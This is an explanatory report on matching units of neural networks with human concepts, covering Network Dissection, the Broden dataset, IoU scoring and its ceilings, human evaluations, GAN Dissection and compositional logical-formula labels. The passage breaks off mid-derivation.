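# Matching the units of a neural network with human concepts

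## What is compared: units, activations and labelled concepts

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "kitchen", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose how the steps are arranged, and training sets the numbers used in them, but nobody decides what the intermediate values should represent. One way to find out is to record how strongly a single part of the network responds to thousands of images, then look for a human concept, such as "lamp" or "striped", that is present where the response is high and absent where it is low. If a concept matches well, researchers name the part after it.

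Matching parts of a neural network with concepts is called neuron labelling, neuron identification or neuron explanation. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the procedure for image classifiers and measured the "alignment" of parts of the network with concepts. "Concept alignment" also has two other meanings, which this report does not cover. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use it to mean that people and AI systems understand the world through the same concepts, which they think has to come before any agreement on values. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, apply it to probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a chosen concept from a network's internal values. They call a probe aligned if it has learned that concept and not something that tends to appear alongside it. Labelling starts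 with a part of the network and searches for a matching concept, whereas a probe searches the network for a concept chosen in advance.

### Units and their activations

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer below and produces a new list for the layer above. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes the neuron, the network's basic component, as having two parts, a weighted sum and an activation function. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and applies the activation function, which is fixed, to the total. A common activation function keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. With this function, a neuron with weights of 2, 1 and −3 that receives 1, 0.5 and 0 outputs 2.5. If the third input rises to 1, the total falls to −0.5 and the neuron outputs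 0.

That result is the neuron's *activation* on the input in question. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, apply each small set of weights at every position of the image. The outputs of one set form a *channel*. A channel gives one number at each position, so its response to an image is a grid of numbers called the *activation map*. High values show where in the image the channel's pattern occurs. The maps shrink with depth. In the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues examined in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), the first layer has 96 channels with maps of 55 by 55 positions, and the fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels with maps of 13 by 13. Two layers near the top have 4,096 neurons each, and each of these neurons gives a single number.

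A *unit* is any part of a network that gives one number, or one map of numbers, per input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also counts weighted combinations of neurons, known as directions, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a different list in which only a few entries are non-zero at a time. The paper leaves out larger components, such as the attention heads of language models, which do not reduce to a single number.

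### Turning a concept into a list

Researchers disagree about what counts as a concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a reusable piece of information that one can recognise across different contexts, and they allow for concepts that a network uses but people have no word for. Labelling methods need a narrower definition, in which a concept is a property with a human name that an input, or a region of an input, has or lacks. If a unit responds to something people have no name for, these methods can only give it a poor label or none.

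To compare a unit with a concept, a method must represent both as lists with one entry for each input in a fixed set, called the *probing dataset*. The list $a_k$ contains the activation of unit $k$ on each input. The *concept vector* $c_t$ indicates whether, or how strongly, concept $t$ is present in each input.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, in that order. The concept vector for "dog" is [1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0], for "cat" [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0], for "pet" [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0], and for "animal" [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. If a unit has high activations on the first three pictures and low ones on the rest, rounding high to 1 and low to 0 gives [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0], which matches the vector for "pet".

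The entries can also be fractions between 0 and 1. If seven out of ten people find the concept in a picture, the entry can be 0.7. If a pretrained model labels the picture, the entry can be the probability it assigns to the concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly defines a concept as a function that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. An entry can also stand for part of an input. A channel's activation map can be compared with a map of the concept pixel by pixel, and in a language model each word or word fragment can have its own entry.

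### The common form and the choices it leaves open

With both lists in hand, the rest is short. The method records $a_k$, obtains a concept vector $c_t$ for every candidate concept $t$, computes an *agreement score* $s(a_k, c_t)$ for each pair, and keeps the best-scoring concept as the unit's *label*:

$$\text{label}(k) = \arg\max_{t}\; s(a_k, c_t)$$

In the animal example, the score could be intersection over union (IoU), the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. The unit is active on three pictures. "Dog" applies to two of those and to no others, so its IoU is 2/3. The IoU of "cat" is 1/3. "Animal" applies to all three active pictures but also to three inactive ones, so its IoU is 3/6. "Pet" applies to exactly the three active pictures, so its IoU is 1 and it is the best match.

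Under the formula, some candidate always scores highest, however badly it fits, so a label means little without its score. Bau and colleagues, for instance, call a unit a detector only if its best score exceeds a minimum.

Oikarinen and colleagues developed this notation for a slightly different task, checking a label that has already been proposed. A check evaluates $s$ once, and labelling repeats this for every candidate. They found that the checks in 19 earlier studies look quite different from one another, but almost all reduce to some function of $a_k$ and $c_t$. They also warn against using the same inputs to find a label and then check it, since a label can fit the quirks of those particular images.

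The formula leaves four choices open. One is the unit to score, which may be a single neuron, a channel, a direction or a sparse-autoencoder feature. Each option rests on an assumption about where in the network concepts are found.

The probing dataset also limits which labels a unit can receive, because a concept that never occurs in it cannot become a label, even if it is exactly what the unit responds to. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own image collection.

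The *concept source* is whatever supplies the concept vectors. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) sorts methods for vision models roughly by concept source. Some use datasets in which people have marked the concepts. Others, such as *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), need no marked data and use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, to score how well a word fits an image. A third group uses a generative language model to write the descriptions. Some methods mix these approaches. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a separate vision model marked 1,825 concepts in the probing images, pixel by pixel, and each channel of a scene classifier took the label of the concept that its map overlapped best. Another option is to generate images from text such as "a striped cat" and count the concept as present in them.

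The source of the labels also determines how wide the search is. *LINE* (2026) distinguishes methods that use a fixed list of labels, methods that accept any list the user supplies, methods that join simple concepts into logical formulas, and methods that have a language model write free text. Free-text methods start without a list of candidates, but they may still work the same way as the others, by generating candidates and scoring them. For example, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses a vision-language model to propose labels and a CLIP-like model to choose among them.

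The last choice is the score. Options include IoU and correlation, and Oikarinen and colleagues compare 18 scores. The choice matters because a score that only measures whether the concept is present in the pictures that activate the unit would give "animal" and "pet" the same perfect mark if all those pictures showed pets.

### Grandmother cells and object detectors

Neuroscientists asked whether single brain cells represent concepts long before anyone asked the same about units in image classifiers. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea to the 1960s, when Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to the sight of one's grandmother and Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells, high in the cortical hierarchy, that code for categories of objects. *ConceptTracer* (2026) still refers to the grandmother cell when discussing whether single artificial neurons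 are interpretable.

The best-known evidence came from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. Eight epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures, looked at pictures on a laptop. A first session used about 94 pictures to find which ones drove a response. Later sessions showed three to eight different views of the same people, animals, buildings or objects. Of 993 recorded units (in this field, one cell or a few that the electrode cannot tell apart), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded across different views of the same thing.

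One unit fired at all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all at the other 80 pictures in the session. In the notation above, $a_k$ lists the unit's 87 responses and $c_t$ has a one for each of the seven photographs. The score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which amounts to the chance that a random Aniston photograph from the seven gets a stronger response than a random picture from the other 80. A useless match scores about 0.5, and this one scored 1.00. To test whether luck could explain the result, Quian Quiroga and colleagues repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of seven pictures, and none scored as high.

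They were cautious in their conclusions because some units responded to more than one person, and half an hour with a patient covers only a small fraction of what a person can see. Their strongest argument for caution is statistical. If a cell responded to only one of the thousands of people a patient knows, the chance of finding that person among ninety or so pictures would be tiny, so the fact that such cells were easy to find suggests that each one responds to more than one thing. For example, the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, so its label was incomplete despite a perfect score over 87 pictures.

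Nine years later Zhou and colleagues applied a similar procedure to artificial networks. Their convolutional network had been trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. They showed paid online workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit. The workers named the common theme, marked the regions that did not fit it, and said whether the theme was, for example, a colour, a texture, an object part or an object. In each layer about 60 per cent of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their regions. The themes tended to be colours and simple elements in early layers, and objects and scenes in late layers.

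Some units detected objects, which was surprising because the training data named only scenes. In the last convolutional stage, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of the six to a different type of lamp. The objects detected were mostly those useful for recognizing scenes. The number of units per object had a correlation of 0.84 with how often that object best told scenes apart, compared with 0.54 for how often it appeared in the photographs. Of the 256 units in that stage, 115 did not detect objects. The workers saw only images that activated a unit, so they could not tell whether the theme they had named was also common in images that did not activate it.

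Asking people about each unit is slow, and two people may give the same unit different names. Bau and colleagues instead used a fixed collection of labelled images, a procedure they compare to the way neuroscientists study biological neurons. Similar work on language models came later. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), the work that later studies followed had GPT-4 read the passages that most strongly activated a neuron and write an explanation of the neuron.

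### What the labels are for

The usual reason for labelling units is to help people understand a network and so make it safer and more reliable. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* gives the example of skin-lesion classifiers, where one would like to know which visual signs of malignancy a neuron responds to. Bau and colleagues used labels for a more scientific purpose. They compared architectures and training methods by counting how many different concepts matched at least one unit in each network.

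Oikarinen and colleagues find the talk of safety and reliability too vague to test. They propose that the only purpose of a label is to let a person predict which inputs will activate the unit strongly. An agreement score can measure this, but it is a much more modest goal than explaining why the network reached a decision, which is what readers of labels tend to want. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that some neurons may be redundant, and that describing a redundant neuron can mislead people about what drove the decision. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a network's mechanisms leads to a safer system.

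### What lies outside the score

The neuron described earlier has incoming weights of 2, 1 and −3. It also has outgoing weights, say 4 to one neuron in the next layer and −1 to another. When it is active, it raises the first neuron's input and lowers the second's. Its incoming weights show what excites and suppresses it, and its outgoing weights show how it affects the next layer. A unit's *internal structure* consists of its incoming and outgoing weights, its relations to other units, and its effect on the network's output.

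Freiesleben holds that a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the prediction. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) similarly divides methods for explaining neurons into those that measure similarity between activations and concepts and those that look for a causal relationship. The methods described so far are of the first kind, and the objection to them is that the score $s(a_k, c_t)$ depends only on activations and concept vectors, not on a unit's outgoing weights. If all of those weights were set to zero, the unit would no longer affect anything the network does, but it would keep its label and its score.

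## Network Dissection: scoring channels against pixel labels

In the 2014 study of scene classifiers, paid workers had to look at every unit. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published three years later, replaces the workers with a calculation. It treats each channel as if it were meant to outline one kind of thing in photographs (a task called segmentation) and measures how well the channel's outlines match ones that people have drawn. This requires a large set of images in which people have already outlined many different things.

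### The Broden images

Bau and colleagues built such a set, Broden ("Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset"), by merging five existing collections: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. The colour labels come from a program that gives each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

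| What the labels name | Number of concepts | Average images per concept | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 584 | 491 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Scenes | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Parts of objects | 234 | 854 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Textures | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 | A program |

The five collections used different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored words for position such as "left", and excluded 29 words that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels. If Pascal-Part marks a black pixel as belonging to the left front leg of a cat, the pixel counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black".

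The six counts in the table add up to 1,376, but a figure caption in the same paper gives the number of segmentation tasks as 1,197. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, prints the same six counts and also gives the total as 1,197. Neither paper explains the difference of 179. The table probably counts some labels twice because they belong to two categories. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released allows a label to occur in several categories and then assigns it to one "primary" category.

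### From activation map to score

The method runs every Broden image through the network and stores each channel's activation map. It does not change the network and requires no additional training.

It then sets a threshold $T_k$ for each channel $k$, chosen so that the channel's activations exceed it at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Network Dissection sets each channel's threshold so that half a per cent of its activations exceed it. Using the same percentage for every channel makes them comparable, even though some have much larger activations than others. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the fifth convolutional layer has maps of 13 by 13 positions, or 169 per image, so a channel exceeds its threshold at less than one position per image on average. A channel that exceeds its threshold across a large part of some images must therefore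 stay below it everywhere in many others.

A 13-by-13 map is too coarse to compare with labels on single pixels, so the method enlarges it to the size of the labelled image using bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. It places each original value at the centre of the unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect that value. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the channel's binary mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.

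If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ with the label $c$, the score is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the vertical bars count pixels. The method adds up the overlaps and the unions over the dataset before dividing, so the result is not an average of scores for single images. A photograph in which a horse fills the frame has more influence on the score for "horse" than one with a horse in the distance.

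For each concept, the sums include only the Broden images that have at least one label from the same category as the concept. Images from the texture collection have no object labels, even when they plainly show an object, so including them would count an object detector's correct activations as errors.

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the channel's label, and the channel counts as a *detector* if that IoU is above 0.04. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count its *unique detectors*, meaning the different concepts that have at least one detector, so a layer with six lamp detectors gets one point for lamps. The cut-off of 0.04 is arbitrary. According to Bau and colleagues, other values change how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank.

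The calculation is cheap compared with paying people. According to the notes released with the code, it takes about 40 minutes for AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer.

### Why the scores are so low

Suppose a channel's mask covers 500 pixels over all the images that count, the label "bed" covers 2,000, and the two share 150. The union is 500 + 2,000 − 150 = 2,350 pixels, so the IoU is 150/2,350, or 0.064. This is above the 0.04 threshold, so the channel counts as a bed detector, although 350 of its 500 pixels lie outside any bed and it misses 1,850 of the 2,000 bed pixels. An overlap of 97 pixels would have been enough to pass the threshold.

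A randomly placed mask covering 0.5 per cent of the pixels would have an expected IoU of at most about 0.005 for a concept of any size, so the cut-off, though low, is at least eight times the score expected by chance. Even good detectors do not score high. On the project page, Bau and colleagues show 30 selected channels that respond to houses, dogs, trains, plants and aeroplanes, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293.

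Part of the reason is the threshold. Take a concept that covers 10 per cent of all pixels and a channel that responds to nothing else. The channel's mask covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels, all of them inside the concept. The overlap is then 0.5 per cent, the union is 10 per cent, and the IoU is 0.05. No channel can do better with this concept. In general, if the mask covers a share $p$ of the pixels and the concept a share $q$,

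$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p, q)}{\max(p, q)}$$

IoU has this ceiling, but some other agreement scores do not. The ceiling is exactly 0.04 for a concept that covers 12.5 per cent of the pixels, so no channel can count as a detector of a concept that covers more. Colours come close to the 12.5 per cent limit. Eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so the average colour covers about 9 per cent and has a ceiling of about 0.055. Common colours have lower ceilings.

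These figures are approximate, because the threshold comes from all of Broden while the sums cover only images with labels in the right category. A channel that is more active on images from one category will have more than 0.5 per cent of its pixels active in those images. The averages in the table imply that Broden has at least 59,250 images, at most about 6,600 of them with a texture label. If a channel were active only on those, its mask would cover about 4.5 per cent of their pixels or more, and its ceiling for a large texture would be many times higher. Enlarging the activation map also changes the share of active pixels a little.

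The choice of threshold affects the labels as well as the scores. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tried values between 0.25 and 4 per cent on AlexNet. At looser thresholds, more channels received general labels such as colours and textures, as one would expect if larger masks raise the maximum possible score for concepts that cover a lot of the image. For example, the best match for both a channel that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses was "brown" at a loose threshold. At thresholds tighter than 0.5 per cent, they found fewer objects. They chose 0.5 per cent because it brings out specific concepts. That is a reasonable aim, but the label then describes only the channel's highest activations, so a channel called "horse" may also respond moderately to anything brown.

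### How people rated the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers used an AlexNet trained on the same scene photographs as the network in the 2014 study, and took the human descriptions of units from that study.

In the procedure described by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, three workers each wrote a short phrase for every unit and said how confident they were. The reference description was the most common phrase or, if the workers disagreed, the most confident one. Other workers then judged whether this description was valid, and units without a valid description were excluded as uninterpretable. For each remaining unit, workers saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, together with a phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions. The phrases included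 both human descriptions and Network Dissection labels, shown in random order without the workers knowing which were which.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 91% | 71% |

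The automatic labels did worse than the human descriptions in every layer, by 45 percentage points in the first and 20 in the fifth. Bau and colleagues attributed the first layer's poor result to Broden, whose colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units there. In the fifth layer, workers accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for object units and 86 per cent for scene units, but only 39 per cent for texture units. They accepted 96 per cent of the human descriptions of the same texture units. The gap is large, although the exact figure means little because there were only 23 texture units.

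The percentages leave out the units that people could not describe. In the fifth layer, 71 per cent of 194 units is about 138, slightly more than half of the layer's 256 units. The ratings are also limited because the workers, as in the 2014 study, saw only regions where the unit was highly active.

Some mismatches were a matter of wording. People described one unit in the fourth layer as responding to horizontal lines, and the algorithm labelled it "crosswalk". Annotators labelled another unit "windows", and the algorithm labelled it "chequered". Both answers are understandable given the images, but they would lead someone to predict different responses to a striped shirt from the first unit, or to a chessboard from the second.

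### Counting concepts in different networks

Bau and colleagues compared image classifiers from 2012 to 2016 by counting the unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of each. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The journal version adds DenseNet, which came second. Since deeper networks tended to have more unique detectors, they suggest that depth makes a network more interpretable.

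The count may reflect the number of channels in a layer as well as the network's depth. Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted object detectors separately in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a workshop paper from the same year. When trained on scenes, AlexNet had 81 channels that detected 40 different objects, and ResNet had 774 that detected 84. ResNet's last convolutional layer has around 2,000 channels and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet has many more chances to match a concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the number of unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divided it by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first. They still prefer the undivided number because they think it better reflects how many different concepts a network covers.

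Bau and colleagues also tested the effect of width. They removed the layers above AlexNet's last convolutional layer, connected that layer to the output through a simple average, and tripled its channels from 256 to 768. The new network had many more unique detectors, and its accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower. Increasing the channels to 1,024 or 2,048 added few further concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts than this, or that there may be no more concepts that help with recognising scenes. Because they also removed layers when they tripled the channels, the experiment does not show how much of the first increase in detectors came from the extra channels.

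Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images sorted by their main object. Bau and colleagues think this is because a scene consists of several objects, so detecting objects helps a network recognise the scene. Dog detectors were the most common kind in the ImageNet networks. In the Places networks, the most common were water detectors in AlexNet and aeroplane detectors in ResNet.

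Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, did much worse. Such tasks include putting the shuffled pieces of an image back in order, colouring a grey photograph, and predicting the sound that goes with a video. Zhou, Bau and colleagues examined twelve of these networks and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The network trained to colour photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense given that its inputs were grey. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the training task requires. A network trained to write captions, which name objects, fits this idea because it developed many object detectors.

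Bau and colleagues also varied the training of AlexNet while keeping its design and data the same. Three runs from different random starting weights gave similar numbers of detectors. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, had the largest effect. It lowered the number of unique detectors considerably, even though accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent.

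Network Dissection suggests that batch normalisation reduces the number of unique detectors because it makes it easier for a network to spread a concept over several channels. A random rotation of the layer, which mixes the channels but loses no information, also reduced the number of unique detectors, by 80 per cent. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single variant of AlexNet. ResNet also uses batch normalisation, and it had the most unique detectors of any network tested.

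Labels can also change when a network learns a new task. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and retrained it on Places. Of the 256 channels in the fifth layer, 139 kept their label and 117 changed. Among the 117, they judged that 47 still responded to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture, 18 to similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object, and that eight showed no clear similarity. A new label therefore does not necessarily mean a complete change of function. For example, one channel changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, but it may have responded to much the same white texture throughout.

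### Concepts that Broden lacks

Network Dissection cannot label a unit with a concept that is missing from Broden, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. The journal version gives the example of the corner of a room, which is easy to see but has no short name. It also notes that some units may be more specific than any Broden label. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap with a small part of the area labelled "chair", so its score might be too low for it to count as a detector.

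A low score can mean that a channel has no clear meaning or that Broden has no label for its meaning. Broden's labels are mostly objects, scenes and parts, so a network whose units respond to other things will seem less interpretable than it is. This could explain some of the gap between supervised and self-supervised networks, but we cannot tell how much from a count of unique detectors.

The obvious remedy is to extend the dataset, but each new kind of concept needs more labelled examples, and labelling pixels by hand is slow. *Identifying Interpretable Action Concepts in Deep Networks* (Gutfreund, Feris and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding actions to Broden, since several large collections of labelled actions had appeared by then.

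Zhou, Bau and colleagues also note that the method scores one unit at a time, so it misses concepts that several units represent together. They add that the enlarged map can be a few pixels out of place, because a unit does not always respond most to the centre of its receptive field. This error lowers scores more for units that detect small things than for units that detect large things.

### A segmentation model in place of hand-made masks

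A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce realistic pictures by imitating a set of photographs. *GAN Dissection* (2018) applied Network Dissection's approach to the units of GANs. Because generated pictures have no hand-made labels, it scored each unit against an automatic segmentation of the picture. In one layer of a network that generated dining rooms, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

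*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extended the change to classifiers. This 2020 version takes its concept labels from Unified Perceptual Parsing, a segmentation model trained on labelled scenes from ADE20K, and from a rule that turns pixel values into colour names. The model can label any photograph, so the probing dataset no longer has to be Broden. The study used images from Places365 that the classifier had not seen in training. It also changed the threshold to keep the top 1 per cent of positions.

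Every image now has labels for every category, so the sums can include all the images, and the ceiling derived earlier holds almost exactly. The ceiling is also twice as high. For a concept that covers 10 per cent of the pixels, it is 0.10 instead of 0.05, and it rules out detection at the 0.04 cut-off only for concepts that cover more than 25 per cent.

The list of concepts also differs. It leaves out Broden's scenes and textures, and has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,823, two fewer than the total of 1,825 that the paper gives elsewhere. The list counts the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as separate parts, which would account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts.

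The study applied the new version to VGG-16, a classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The channels two layers earlier matched fewer objects (28) and slightly more parts (25). This agrees with the 2017 finding that object detectors are most common in the last layers.

The model that supplies the labels also makes mistakes. Its mean IoU against human labels was 23.4 per cent for objects, 28.8 per cent for parts and 54.2 per cent for materials. When a channel's active region differs from the model's label for an aeroplane, the channel may be right. If the model labels hangars as aeroplanes and the channel also responds to hangars, the shared mistake raises the channel's score.

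The study checked for this with unit 150, which had an IoU of only 9.0 per cent with the model's aeroplane regions. The training data had no "aeroplane" class, although it had classes such as "airfield" and "hangar". The study then tested the unit on human-labelled ImageNet images, predicting an aeroplane whenever the unit's highest activation in the image exceeded a fixed value. This rule distinguished the two ImageNet aeroplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A unit with a low IoU can evidently still be good at detecting whether an object is in an image, even if it outlines the object badly.

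The 2020 study also qualifies the earlier result on training without labels. It examined a GAN that had learned to generate pictures of kitchens from unlabelled photographs. One of its middle layers had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects, so such units can form without human labels. A generator's units help produce the picture instead of responding to it, and the study also switched some of them off to see what disappeared. One unit matched parts of windows, and its activation predicted whether a picture would contain a large window with 78.2 per cent accuracy. Some pictures had large windows when the unit was inactive, which suggests that other units can produce windows too.

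## Labels that combine several concepts

Network Dissection labels each channel with the one concept that fits it best, but often no single concept fits well. A channel may respond to water of any kind in a dataset that labels "water" and "river" separately, so either label is too narrow. It may respond to birds only when they are in flight, so "bird" is too broad. Or it may respond to several unrelated things, so one label describes only part of what it does.

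*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes unit 106 of a scene classifier, which Network Dissection labels "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. When Mu and Andreas allowed up to ten concepts, the label named eight kinds of sports ground or arena, excluded football fields and railings, and had an IoU of 0.17. A reader with only the label "bullring" would not have expected the unit to respond to a tennis court.

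### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas join concepts into logical formulas with AND, OR and NOT. "Water OR river" covers every pixel that has either label, and "water AND NOT blue" covers the water pixels that are not blue. A formula defines a set of pixels just as a single concept does, so the threshold and the IoU work as they do in Network Dissection.

The large number of possible formulas makes the search difficult. An expression in La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, gives about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts for the 1,198 Broden concepts they use, although some of these formulas are equivalent. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas. It scores all single concepts and keeps the best ten. It then joins each of the ten to every other concept in every allowed way, keeps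 the best ten results, and repeats these two steps until the formulas reach the maximum length.

A small example with invented counts shows the steps. Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels and the dataset has three concepts:

| Concept | Pixels with the label | Of these, pixels in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 120 | 50 |
| River | 60 | 30 |
| Blue | 200 | 10 |

No pixel is labelled both "water" and "river". Five of the fifty blue water pixels are in the mask, as are two of the ten blue river pixels.

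1. "Water" scores 50/(100 + 120 − 50) = 0.29, "river" 30/130 = 0.23 and "blue" 10/290 = 0.03. A search that keeps two candidates continues with "water" and "river".
2. "Water OR river" covers 180 pixels, 80 of them in the mask, and scores 80/200 = 0.40. "Water AND NOT blue" covers 70, with 45 in the mask, and scores 45/125 = 0.36. No other pair scores above 0.29.
3. "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers 120 pixels, 73 of them in the mask, and scores 73/147 = 0.50. "(Water AND NOT blue) OR river" scores 75/155 = 0.48.

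The search returns "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the same label that Mu and Andreas found for a real unit. "Blue" was the worst match on its own, but excluding it improved the match.

Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops candidates that would have become good later. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given maximum length, under the usual restrictions on how concepts combine. They found that beam search returned a different formula for 9 per cent of units in a ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in a DenseNet. The loss in score was small. For the affected ResNet units, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the best formula.

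Two labels with the same IoU can imply different things about a unit. Beam search labeled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so this is untested. The optimal algorithm found a label with the same IoU that applies the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

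### What the formulas revealed

Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 when each label was a single concept and 0.099, or 68 per cent higher, when a label could combine up to ten. Allowing longer labels added little.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged 40 (31 per cent) to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. The other 88 had a meaningful combination of concepts. For 50 of these, the words in the label were related, such as different kinds of tower. Ten had labels that narrowed a concept, such as water that is not blue. The remaining 28 had labels whose words seem unrelated although the images look alike. One of these units was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas interpret it as a detector of vertical rails,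 for which Broden has no label.

That interpretation may well be right, but people reached it by looking at the images and could not have inferred the rails from the formula alone. It is also hard to know how often people looking for a common feature in three randomly chosen objects would find one. The split between 69 and 31 per cent therefore depends partly on judgement.

Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech in either sentence. One unit responded to "nobody" in the second sentence, and another to "man" in the first sentence but not in the second. The network tended to be less accurate when units with higher IoU were active (a correlation of −0.60), whereas the scene classifier tended to be more accurate (0.31).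 Mu and Andreas think this is because a rule simple enough to write as a short formula is usually a bad way to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Mu and Andreas also used the labels to provoke errors. For a given class, they found the units with the largest weights into it and edited an input based on those units' labels. The unit for water that is not blue contributed to the class "swimming hole", and when they made the water in a picture blue, the network classified the picture as "grotto". Several other networks trained on the same scenes made the same mistake, so they infer that a bias in the training photographs causes it. Another unit contributed to "clean room" and also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the classification from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network they had examined, so they regard this as a quirk of that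 network. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made the text network wrongly predict "contradiction".

These edits are better evidence for the labels than the IoU is, because each one is a prediction about an input that the search did not use. However, Mu and Andreas show only a few selected examples and do not say how often such edits failed. They also chose the units by their outgoing weights, which the agreement score does not include.

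### Why longer formulas score higher

A search over labels of up to ten concepts includes every single-concept label, so its best possible score cannot be lower than the best single-concept score. Mean IoU was therefore likely to rise whatever the units do. Mu and Andreas report that the rise is statistically significant, but this shows only that there was a rise.

The arithmetic of IoU makes improvement easy when scores are low. The union of a mask and a label consists of the mask plus the label's pixels outside it. If the mask has $M$ pixels and the label has $I$ pixels inside it and $E$ outside it, the IoU is $I/(M+E)$. Adding "OR $d$" brings in $i$ new pixels inside the mask and $e$ outside it, so the new score is

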